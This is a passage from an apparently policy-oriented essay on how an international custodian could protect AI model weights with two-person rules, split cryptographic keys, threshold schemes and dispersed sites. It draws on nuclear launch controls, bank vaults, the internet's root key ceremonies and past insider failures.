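Two officers who conspired could still turn their keys, so the system also involves other crews. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, quotes an Air Force code controller who says that a launch takes votes from two crews. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) suggest a slightly weaker protection. At least two launch centres must normally monitor each missile and be able to block its launch. After a single vote, a timer runs for at least 30 minutes so that other crews have time to notice the vote and cancel it. This implies that a single vote could take effect if nobody cancelled it, presumably so that one surviving crew could still retaliate after an attack. A custodian has no comparable need to act after a disaster, so its requests should lapse if too few people respond.

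The rules also let one officer sleep on duty, since people cannot pay attention all the time, but both must be awake if the sealed codes are out of their locked container, the blast door is not secured or almost any visitor is in the room. The crew inspects numbered seals on the equipment at every changeover. No individual or courier team may hold a combination of codes that reveals everything needed for a launch, and anyone who has had access to the current codes needs an escort inside a launch centre.

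### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon that keeps anyone without the code from arming it. The United States developed these locks partly because it had stationed weapons with its NATO allies. Members and staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took an interest in them from 1960. After inspecting NATO bases, the committee recommended electronic devices to improve custody. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records President Kennedy's June 1962 decision to buy locks for all the weapons at NATO commands, including those meant for American forces. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, says the locks were meant to stop an ally from seizing a weapon or a "psychotic" individual from firing one.

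According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, an American official named Pender pointed out that a lock could not prevent a seizure but would probably remove the main motive for one. Encryption would do much the same for AI weights in a data centre on a member state's territory.

The Pentagon's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) states that the locks "delay" unauthorised use, and it defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, without absolute assurance. Some weapons have further protection, such as a system that destroys critical parts if someone tampers with the weapon.

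An early lock had a four-digit code, and each of two custodians knew two of the digits. Neither could open the lock with those digits alone, but each had only 100 possible codes to try, compared with 10,000 for an outsider.

Staff who see a lock as an obstacle may also defeat it themselves. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the command in charge of the missiles had kept the codes set to eight zeros until 1977 because it feared the locks would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. Whoever is right, the custodian's inspectors should test whether staff follow the rules on an ordinary working day, as well as whether the equipment allows them to.

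### Vaults and payment keys

Banks apply dual control to their vaults by splitting the combination between two employees or by fitting two locks. Both employees sign for what they remove. The rule can weaken when someone who knows one half of the combination learns the other while covering for an absent colleague, so the bank has to change the combination whenever someone switches halves or leaves.

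Dual control stops an employee from stealing alone, but it did not stop the Northern Bank robbers, who threatened the families of both key holders. It is also weak against two employees who agree to steal. Banks rotate staff between posts to break up such partnerships and to let a successor see what each employee has been doing.

A fraud at India's Punjab National Bank shows the risk of not rotating staff. In 2018 the bank reported about $1.8 billion in fraudulent transactions at a Mumbai branch. Investigators accused a deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, of issuing unauthorised guarantees for a jeweller's companies with the help of a junior colleague. Shetty had stayed in the same section for about seven years, although the bank normally moved staff much sooner. The scheme came to light after he retired, when the companies asked for more guarantees and his successors demanded collateral.

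Compulsory leave has a similar effect over a shorter time. Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, took only four days off in 2007. He later told investigators that a trader who takes no holiday does not want to leave his book to someone else. At a custodian, a long absence could expose an administrator who had to keep altering the logs, but it would reveal less about a corrupt key holder who had already copied everything she wanted.

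Banks and card companies also hold cryptographic keys, including the ones that protect customers' PINs. The payment card industry's PIN security standard requires firms to divide these keys between people so that no one person learns anything about the whole key. The same principle works for a four-digit code such as 7314. One holder receives a random number, say 2958, and the other receives 5466. To recover the code, they add the numbers digit by digit and drop any tens, so 9 + 4 gives 3. Either holder alone still faces all 10,000 possible codes, compared with 100 for the early nuclear lock.

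The standard also requires that a group of holders large enough to assemble the key not all report directly to the same manager, unless the firm is too small to avoid it. Otherwise the manager could tell each of them to hand over a component, and the key's security would depend on the manager's honesty. An international custodian should extend the rule to home governments, which may have more influence over a key holder than her manager does.

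### Cipher keys and system administrators

A bank can discover a theft by counting its cash, but an inventory does not reveal that someone has photographed a cipher key, because the original is still in the safe. Someone therefore has to notice the copying as it happens. *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, describes how the US armed forces have kept anyone from being alone with top secret keys since the Walker case. The safe has two combination locks, the cipher equipment has two locking devices and a physical barrier, and no one person may have the means to open either.

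System administrators are harder to watch. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as an administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced that it would introduce a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 administrators. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, compared the rule to the handling of nuclear weapons. Alexander also planned to automate much of the administrators' work and cut their number by about 90 percent.

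Putting the rule into practice took much longer. In 2018 the NSA's inspector general reported that the agency had still not properly implemented two-person access controls for its data centres and equipment rooms. Launch officers perform a few actions that they have rehearsed many times, whereas an administrator may type hundreds of commands a day, any of which could copy a file. A colleague watching her will soon lose track. A more reliable system would use software to hold each dangerous command until a second administrator has read and approved it, and would keep a log that neither can edit.

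| | Nuclear forces | Banks and payment firms | Cipher keys and administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is split | Launch keys, lock combinations and codes | Vault combinations and components of cryptographic keys | Safe combinations; approval of sensitive commands |
| Who is paired | Two trained members of a reliability programme | Two employees, with key components spread across reporting lines | Two people authorised to handle the keys or systems |
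| What is logged | Seal numbers, code handling and breaches of the rule | Vault openings, signatures and envelope numbers | Receipt, use and destruction of keys; administrators' commands |
| What hinders collusion | Other crews that can block a launch | Rotation, compulsory leave and audits | Clearances, inspections and frequent key changes |

### Missile officers who did not report one another

A pair protects a secret only if its members act independently, understand the task, pay attention and are willing to report each other. That willingness failed on a large scale at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which had roughly 190 launch officers, according to *Cheating at Malmstrom* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2014). In 2013, agents investigating drug use found answers to a proficiency test on officers' phones (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*).

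The Malmstrom cheating inquiry eventually implicated 100 officers, nine of whom the Air Force cleared (*Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), 79 officers had substantiated misconduct. *ICBM Force Leaders Removed from Command in Cheating Scandal* (Jacobson, 2014) reports that they had either cheated or known about the cheating and kept quiet.

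If the Air Force had paired the 190 officers at random, both members of about one crew in six would have been among the 79. Friends who shared answers might have served together more often than chance would predict. All of them had passed the checks of the Personnel Reliability Program, and their daily work depended on a rule requiring them to report each other's mistakes.

Cheating on a test is far less serious than helping with an unauthorized missile launch, and many officers who tolerated the cheating would presumably have stopped a launch. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders effectively demanded perfect scores. Investigators found that some of those commanders also tacitly condoned rule-bending, according to the Observer-Reporter. An officer who reported a friend would have ended the friend's career over something their superiors seemed to accept. The final report concluded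 that the cheating might have stayed hidden without the drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Cheating Linked to Flawed Leadership*.

Key holders could slip into the same habit with minor breaches, such as approving a request before reading it or letting a tired colleague skip a check. Making every small lapse grounds for dismissal would encourage them to cover for one another. It would be better to forgive honest mistakes that are reported promptly and punish concealment.

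Missile crews also had lapses of attention. The Associated Press reported in October 2013 that the Air Force had twice that year caught crews breaking the rules by leaving the blast door open while one officer slept. A duty roster still lists two people when one of them is asleep and unable to detect anything.

### The flight from Minot

On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached 12 cruise missiles to a B-52 bomber, which was to take them to Louisiana for disposal. Six of the missiles still carried nuclear warheads, which someone should have removed first. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Louisiana the next morning. For about 36 hours nobody knew the warheads were missing, until a ground crew in Louisiana noticed them that evening.

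Several teams had handled the missiles, and each should have checked what was inside. Some skipped the check because they assumed an earlier team had removed the warheads. The bomber's navigator inspected only the six missiles under one wing, which carried dummy warheads.

Checks that depend on one another add little protection. Seven key holders who all read the same altered screen, for example, are no safer than one. The airmen were not disloyal, and most worked alongside colleagues who could have stopped them, but the two-person rule for nuclear weapons takes effect only when people know they are handling a nuclear weapon.

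A custodian could make the same mistake with a module labelled as wiped, or with a supposed test key that unlocks a real model. Staff should treat every module as live until two people have tested it. The Air Force's missile rules include a useful safeguard for certain launch tests. After one team has prepared a missile, two people who took no part in the work must inspect it. The pair will be more independent if they finish their own checklist before seeing the first team's.

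### Why more guards can mean less security

American officials responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by adding guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could leave a site less secure. In Ghaffarzadegan's summary of the argument (*How a System Backfires*, 2008), this can happen in three ways.

Adding guards can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that makes every part of a system fail. A second aircraft engine helps if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Likewise, an extra guard could let attackers in. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

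Sagan also warned of shirking, in which each guard does less because she expects the others to act. His third concern was overcompensation. Managers who feel safer with more guards may take risks that cancel out the benefit, such as storing more dangerous material in one place.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had assumed the strength of these effects, because nobody had published data on them. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by 15 percent or 5 percent of its current value with each added guard. The table gives the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

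| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15 percent each time | Minus 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard improves security in all three versions, but their results for the sixth differ sharply. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported Sagan on common-mode errors and shirking. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. But because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are consistent but not how large the effects are at a real site. According to CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

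Bunn also pointed out that a larger staff makes a two-person rule possible. This is the strongest reply for a custodian, because the effect of adding a person depends on how that person is used. Suppose two employees each have an independent 2 percent chance of being corrupt. Hiring the second raises the risk of theft from 2 percent to about 4 percent if either can open the safe alone, but lowers it to 0.04 percent if both are needed. Sagan's common-mode error still matters when both are needed. An additional 1 percent chance that one employer, government or gang controls both people would raise the risk to just over 1 percent, about 26 times the figure for independent employees.

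A two-person rule stops an insider from acting alone, as long as neither person can bypass it. Most of the remaining risk comes from what the two people have in common. A third approver from the same office would do little to reduce that risk, and would make it more likely that a legitimate request is blocked.

### Pairs from rival states

American rules already let foreign nationals from an equivalent reliability programme serve alongside Americans on some teams at allied bases. However, these arrangements are between allies, and the United States keeps custody of a weapon until a valid order has arrived through both American and NATO channels. American custodians then hand the weapon to the allied unit.

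A custodian that paired, for example, an American engineer with a Chinese one would face less risk of shirking, because the two would be unlikely to skip a check out of friendship. They would also share fewer sources of pressure than the Malmstrom officers, who had the same commanders, careers and exams.

Two people who distrust each other still need the technical knowledge to check each other's work. If an American engineer understands the module's software and his Chinese counterpart has seen only the manual, she can watch him closely and still miss what he does. Both need the same training, documents and test equipment, and enough of a common language to challenge an unexpected step. Export controls or secrecy rules could prevent this, so member states would have to resolve those restrictions before choosing the equipment.

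Rivals may also report each other too readily. An accusation could be sincere, or a government could have ordered it to force out a capable opponent. Video and a tamper-evident record of every command would help investigators tell the difference. Each side could also put its own numbered seal on a module, so neither would have to take the other's word that nobody had opened it.

Spandau prison in West Berlin is a precedent for joint custody by rivals. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which occupied Germany after the Second World War, ran it together for 40 years, taking monthly turns to supply the guard. The arrangement lasted through the Cold War's worst crises, but it was very hard to change. The Western powers favoured releasing the last prisoner, Rudolf Hess, on humanitarian grounds, but the Soviet Union refused, and he stayed there until he died in 1987. Rivals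 who share custody of an AI model and watch each other well may similarly find it easy to keep the model locked but hard to agree on any use of it.

Mixed pairing is also less effective against spies who conceal whom they work for. Suppose the custodian has 12 technicians, six from each of two rival blocs, and two of the 12 secretly work for the same service. With random pairing, the chance that a pair consists of both agents is 1 in 66. If both agents come from the same bloc, a rule that every pair must be mixed reduces this to zero. But if the service has recruited one technician in each bloc, the rule raises the chance to 1 in 36, because it excludes 30 harmless pairs.

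The custodian should therefore combine mixed pairing with rotation and draw pairs at random shortly before each job. Two agents would then rarely know in advance when they would work together, and honest technicians would be less likely to become close enough to excuse each other's lapses.

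## Splitting keys across people, places and states

Two-person rules protect a key while someone is handling it. The custodian must also decide how many people, in how many countries, have to agree before the key can be used. The organisations that manage the internet's root key have faced the same decision since 2010, and they publish their arrangements in unusual detail.

### The internet's root key

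The domain name system turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let software check that an address is genuine. The key that makes each signature is itself verified with another key, in a chain that ends at a single root key. Someone who stole the root key could use it to help pass off a false address as a real one.

ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates the root key through its affiliate PTI. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) describes who must cooperate to use the key. PTI keeps copies in hardware security modules at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. Each site has seven crypto officers, three of whom must take part to activate a module. Each officer's smart card stays in a safe deposit box at the site, and the officer takes home only the key to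 the box. A ceremony administrator and a witness must enter the safe room together, and two safe controllers must give access to the modules and cards. Using the root key therefore requires at least seven people in four roles.

Seven others, the recovery key share holders, each keep a card for use in a disaster. PTI holds encrypted backups of the root key, and unlocking them takes five of the seven cards. The holders store their cards in tamper-evident bags in scattered places under their own control.

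IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* says there are usually four ceremonies a year (IANA is the name for PTI's registry work). At each one, the officers help sign the working keys that will protect the root for the next three months. One officer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the officers check seals and serial numbers while ICANN's staff follow a script, and that the ceremony is streamed live. The officers never handle the key material. A failed safe lock once caused a two-day delay.

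IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names the 21 current officers and recovery holders, who live in 17 countries, including Chile, China, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. There are also 12 reserves. All are unpaid volunteers. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, nobody from ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root's records, may serve. Officers can be required to retire after five years, but no more than one leaves for that reason at each regular ceremony. Recovery holders have no term limit, and three of the seven have served since 2010.

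### The arithmetic of thresholds

PTI designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a colluding group is below one in a million, assuming that 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. The officers' threshold does not come close to that target by itself. If each of n holders has an independent probability p of being corrupt, the chance that at least k of them are corrupt is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

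where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. With seven holders and a p of 0.05, there is a 0.38 percent chance that at least three are corrupt, or about 1 in 270. For a threshold of five, the largest term is 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95², and the total is about 6 in a million. That still misses the target.

The staff who control the rooms and safes have to supply the rest of the protection. Suppose an attacker needs one particular administrator and one particular witness, each with a 5 percent chance of being corrupt. The attacker also needs one safe controller from each of two pairs, and each pair has a 9.75 percent chance of including someone corrupt. Multiplying these probabilities by the officers' 0.38 percent gives about 9 in 100 million, well within the target. But if the attacker can choose among four administrators and four witnesses, the figure rises to 1.2 in a million.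 The custodian would therefore have to keep these groups small as well as set a high threshold.

All these results depend heavily on the assumed 5 percent. At 10 percent, the five-of-seven risk is 29 times higher. The formula also treats holders as corrupt or honest from the start, whereas an attacker who badly wants a key will keep approaching holders until enough of them give in, and contingent bribes can make that cheaper.

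The table compares the risks of disclosure and denial at each threshold. It uses the same 5 percent for the chance that a holder is unavailable because of death, arrest or a lost card.

| Threshold | Disclosure: enough holders are corrupt | Denial: too many holders are unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 1 in 9.6 million |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 6 in a million |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 6 in a million | 0.38% |
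| 6 of 7 | 1 in 9.6 million | 4.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 30% |

The root key's low threshold for everyday use makes sense, because a missed ceremony could eventually disrupt the internet and PTI can replace a stolen key. PTI also signs in advance, so if it discovered at a ceremony that the key was gone, it would still have at least 33 days of signatures. It aims to publish a temporary replacement within 48 hours.

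A custodian cannot recall a decrypted model, and a stockpile of keys for future use could itself be stolen. It therefore has more reason to require five of seven key holders for ordinary requests and to accept that illness or a cancelled flight will sometimes delay a request. If each holder has a 10 percent chance of being away on a given day, fewer than five will be available on about one day in 40. Such a delay does little harm as long as no share is permanently lost.

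### An election that nobody could count

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the leading scholarly society for cryptographers, could not recover the result of its election. Members had spent a month voting for seven directors and officers through Helios, an online voting system. Three trustees each held a key, and Helios needed all three to decrypt the tally. Two trustees supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his. The IACR called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

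The IACR had required all three keys so that no two trustees could secretly read votes or work out the result. heise online's *WTF* remarks that collusion must have seemed a much greater risk to these experts than locking themselves out. If each trustee has a 5 percent chance of losing a key, a three-of-three rule fails 14 percent of the time and a two-of-three rule only 0.7 percent. But if each has a 5 percent chance of colluding, the two-of-three rule raises the chance that enough of them collude from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 140. The IACR accepted this risk and switched to two of three, replaced Yung, who had resigned, and held the vote again. An AI custodian that lost a key would have to train the model again.

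The year before, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira had pointed out in *REACTIVE* that losing any one key would stop a Helios count. They also described a fix that needs no advanced mathematics. Suppose three trustees choose the secret numbers 2, 1 and 4. The full key is their sum, 7, which nobody ever calculates. The trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of her number to the person on her left. Each trustee now has two of the three numbers, so any two trustees together have all three.

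Creating a key jointly like this is safer than having one official generate and split it, because that official could keep a copy. The joint process still needs careful design. Benaloh and colleagues found that in one published method for elections, dishonest trustees could manipulate the process so that one of them knew the whole key, yet every check by an honest trustee would pass. Requiring all the trustees to prove that they know their own secret numbers prevents this.

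Fear of losing a key can also lead an organisation to undo the split. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, citizens acted as trustees using devices and software that election officials had given them. A trustee's fingerprint activated each device. But the officials also copied the keys onto thumb drives in case a device failed, and stored the drives and devices in the same safe. Although the system formally required a threshold of trustees, whoever controlled that safe could probably have read the votes alone. If a custodian needs backups, it should let holders keep spare copies of their own shares, but never let its administrators collect them.

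### Holders who fall together

The figures so far assume that each holder's corruption is independent of everyone else's. Suppose instead that three of the seven holders come from one bloc of allied states, and that its leading government has a 1 percent chance of gaining control of all three, perhaps through laws that compel them to help. It would then need two of the other four. The chance that at least two of those are corrupt is 1.4 percent, so the total risk under a five-of-seven rule is

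0.01 × 0.014 + 0.99 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.00015,

or about 1.5 in 10,000. This is 24 times the risk with independent holders, even though the government fails 99 times out of 100. The risk of denial rises as well, from 0.38 to about 1.4 percent, since a government that controls three holders can block the key by keeping them at home. Limiting the bloc to two holders would cut the disclosure risk to about 1.8 in 100,000.

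Counting nationalities can miss this problem. Two of the root key's seven recovery holders live in the United States. One lives in Denmark and one in the Czech Republic, both American allies in NATO, and another lives in New Zealand, a close intelligence partner. Together they meet the threshold of five. Nothing suggests that these governments have ever considered using them. But even a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would is more than 160 times the 6 in a million calculated for independent holders. Chinese or Russian negotiators would surely count allies this way before agreeing to a similar list for AI keys.

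An employer can link people in the same way. The staff who guard the root key's rooms and safes work for ICANN or PTI, and both sites are in the same country. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause, such as a secret government order, compromises all four of the staff an attacker needs. Even with independent officers, the overall risk rises to about 4 in a million, which exceeds the design's target.

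Key holders who rely on the same software can also all be deceived at once, as happened at Bybit. Benaloh and colleagues observed that election trustees typically all run the same program and press the buttons they are told to, so a dishonest organiser could add an extra decryption request without anyone noticing. The Swiss postal service limits this risk by running its four key-holding computers on four different operating systems, although the teams in charge of them all seem to answer to it. A custodian's key holders would need independent displays and enough training to refuse a request.

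### Requiring shares from every bloc

If a treaty splits a key between two rival blocs, at least one of them will have a veto or sole control. Either bloc A needs bloc B's cooperation to use the key, in which case B can block it, or A can use the key alone. Adding holders within the blocs or changing the threshold does not change this. A custodian that wants to avoid both outcomes needs holders from states outside both blocs.

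With three blocs of three holders each, the custodian could require any six of the nine shares, two of the three holders from every bloc, or two of the three holders from any two blocs. For the second rule, it would split the key into three numbers that add up to the key, assign one to each bloc, and divide each number among that bloc's holders with a two-of-three threshold. The table compares these rules, again assuming 5 percent for both corruption and unavailability. The second figure in each cell also accounts for a 1 percent chance that one government takes over, or withdraws, all three holders in its bloc.

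| Rule | Disclosure risk, per million | Denial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any 6 of the 9 | 1.2, rising to 23 | 0.06%, rising to 0.33% |
| 2 of 3 from every bloc | 0.4, rising to 0.9 | 2.2%, rising to 3.1% |
| 2 of 3 from any two blocs | 157, rising to 300 | 0.02%, rising to 0.03% |

Requiring holders from every bloc is the only one of these rules that keeps the chance of compromise below one in a million when a government can take its bloc's holders together, because two other blocs still have to fail. But it also makes requests by far the easiest to block. The percentages understate this because they count only accidents and a small chance of government action, while a government that controls two holders in its own bloc can stop every request whenever it likes.

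How much a veto matters depends on the treaty's purpose. A veto keeps a restricted model locked, which is how the members want it most of the time, so they could tolerate one more easily than internet users could tolerate a blocked root key. However, a government could use its veto to extract concessions, for instance by refusing to release a model for medical research until the others lift a sanction.

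A bloc that leaves the treaty is more dangerous than one that refuses a request. If it takes its shares with it, nobody can ever use the key again, and the remaining members can't issue new shares because that also requires the missing shares. The custodian would need an exit rule from the start. For example, it could create a second set of shares that lets any two blocs use the key without the third if all six of their holders agree. This would keep the models usable after a withdrawal, but each bloc would have to accept that the other two could combine against it. A bloc might accept this more readily if the modules enforced a wait of several months before the second set could be used, giving it time to object.

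### Renewing shares and re-encrypting weights

A threshold becomes weaker over the years if an attacker can collect shares one at a time. In 1995, Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung, who later lost the IACR key, published a remedy called proactive secret sharing, which replaces all the shares at regular intervals without changing or reassembling the key.

In the earlier two-of-three example, the secret was 7, the line was y = 7 + 4x, and the holders had the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). To renew the shares, the holders add a random line that crosses the vertical axis at zero, such as y = 2x. Their new points are (1, 13), (2, 19) and (3, 25), which lie on the line y = 7 + 6x, so the secret is still 7. But a thief who copied (1, 11) before the renewal and steals (2, 19) after it will draw a line through them and get 3 instead of 7. In the real method, each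 holder contributes a random line, so nobody knows the total change.

Renewing the shares greatly reduces the risk if thefts are rare and brief. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2 percent chance each year of copying any given share. Without renewal, he has a 0.3 percent chance of holding at least five of the seven shares after ten years. If the holders renew their shares every year, he has to copy five in the same year, and the ten-year risk drops to less than one in a million. Renewal would not stop a recruited holder like Walker. Holders must also erase their old shares, because any five from the same year can still rebuild the key.

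The custodian should also renew the shares whenever a holder leaves. According to IANA, when two recovery holders for the root key left in April 2024, the ceremony that installed their successors also reissued the recovery cards. The custodian also has to fill vacancies promptly, because each removal leaves the system less able to survive the next failure, as Benaloh and colleagues note about machines that hold shares.

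If the custodian suspects that someone has the key itself, renewing the shares does not help, because the new shares still reconstruct the stolen key. The data centre then has to decrypt the weights file and encrypt it again with a new working key. Changing only the custodian's own key is quick, but it is not enough if the thief has already used that key to unlock the old working key. Re-encrypting two terabytes at a gigabyte a second takes about 33 minutes for each copy, during which the decrypted weights pass through a machine that the custodian may not control.

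| What the attacker has | Does renewing the shares help? | Does re-encrypting the weights help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than k shares, with or without an encrypted copy | Yes, if the holders erase the old shares | Only if the custodian also destroys the old key |
| The key, but no encrypted copy | No | Yes, if every old copy is gone |
| The key and an old encrypted copy | No | No |

In the last case, nothing the custodian does to its own files or shares will affect the attacker's copy. A government with a data centre on its territory could have copied the file years earlier, and the custodian could not prove otherwise. Re-encryption is therefore least useful against the member states that are the custodian's most likely adversaries. It works better against a criminal gang that has extorted a key but has not yet found the file.

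Retired signing keys are less dangerous in a thief's hands than retired decryption keys. ICANN switched to a new root key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Once software stops trusting the old key, a thief gains nothing from stealing it. PTI still plans to delete it in a ceremony in April 2027. A custodian has a stronger reason to destroy its retired decryption keys, and should do so in front of witnesses.

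### Naming or hiding the key holders

Publishing the roster of root key holders helps outsiders trust the key. Anyone can check whether too many holders share a country or an employer, and a holder who attended a ceremony can tell her community what she saw. The roster gives only names and countries of residence, but that is often enough for a kidnapper or an intelligence service to find someone.

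PTI can be this open partly because a gang that seized an officer would get only the key to a deposit box inside a guarded building. The recovery holders are more exposed because they keep their cards themselves, although the cards open only backups that PTI holds. A custodian could follow the officers' model and keep all credentials on its premises, so that a key holder at home has none to hand over.

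Keeping the names secret would make kidnapping and bribery harder to start, but the secret would probably not last. The vetting team, the security staff, the travel office and the holders' families would all have to know something. If 40 people knew the names and each had a 1 percent chance of leaking them each year, the chance of a leak would be 33 percent within one year and 87 percent within five. The governments that nominated or vetted the holders would know from the beginning. Secrecy would protect key holders from gangs more than from states, and it would leave journalists and smaller member states knowing less than the major intelligence services.

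It is probably better to publish the rules, the number of holders and how many come from each country, but withhold the names. Delegates from rival blocs could check the full list in private and confirm that it meets the limits. The public would have to rely on those delegates, but an AI key holder would face more determined enemies than a root key officer does, and her children would be in danger too.

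### A few hardened sites or many dispersed ones

Both of the root key's sites are in the United States. In APNIC's account, an officer worries that government restrictions could keep officers from other regions out of both sites. *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (Hawker, 2025) urges internet engineers to press for moving one site to a country such as Singapore or Switzerland. It notes that ICANN's contract with PTI prohibits PTI from doing root key work outside the United States.

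Adding more sites of the same kind would protect the custodian against losing a key but not against theft. Either of the root key's two sites can use the key alone, so an attacker needs to break into only one. If each site has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance that at least one is breached is about 2 percent with two sites and nearly 5 percent with five.

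The custodian could instead give each site a single share. Modules at different sites can use the key without bringing their shares together. Each one applies its own share to the request and sends out a partial result, and the partial results combine to unlock the working key for the approved data centre. With five sites and a threshold of three, a 1 percent breach risk at each site produces a disclosure risk of about 1 in 100,000. Small sites would be easier to break into than hardened ones, but the risk at each could rise to about 13 percent before this arrangement became worse than two hardened sites with full copies.

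Dispersal also protects against site closures. If each site has a 2 percent chance of being shut down by its host, a fire or a war, the chance of losing both full copies is 0.04 percent, and the chance of losing three of the five sites is about 0.008 percent.

These advantages shrink if the sites have something in common, such as a rigged module from the same supplier or host governments in the same alliance. With five sites and a threshold of three, no bloc should host more than two, so the custodian would need hosts from at least three blocs. It would also have to staff five sites with guards, engineers and two-person teams, and a small organisation might not have enough good people. Three well-staffed sites with a two-of-three threshold, one in each rival bloc and one in a neutral country, may be a more realistic start. If each site has a 1 percent risk of breach, the disclosure risk is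 about 3 in 10,000, still far below the 2 percent for two full copies.

The host countries will be hard to change once the custodian has built its vaults and hired local staff. The founding treaty should therefore name the hosts and explain how members can move a site if its host becomes hostile.
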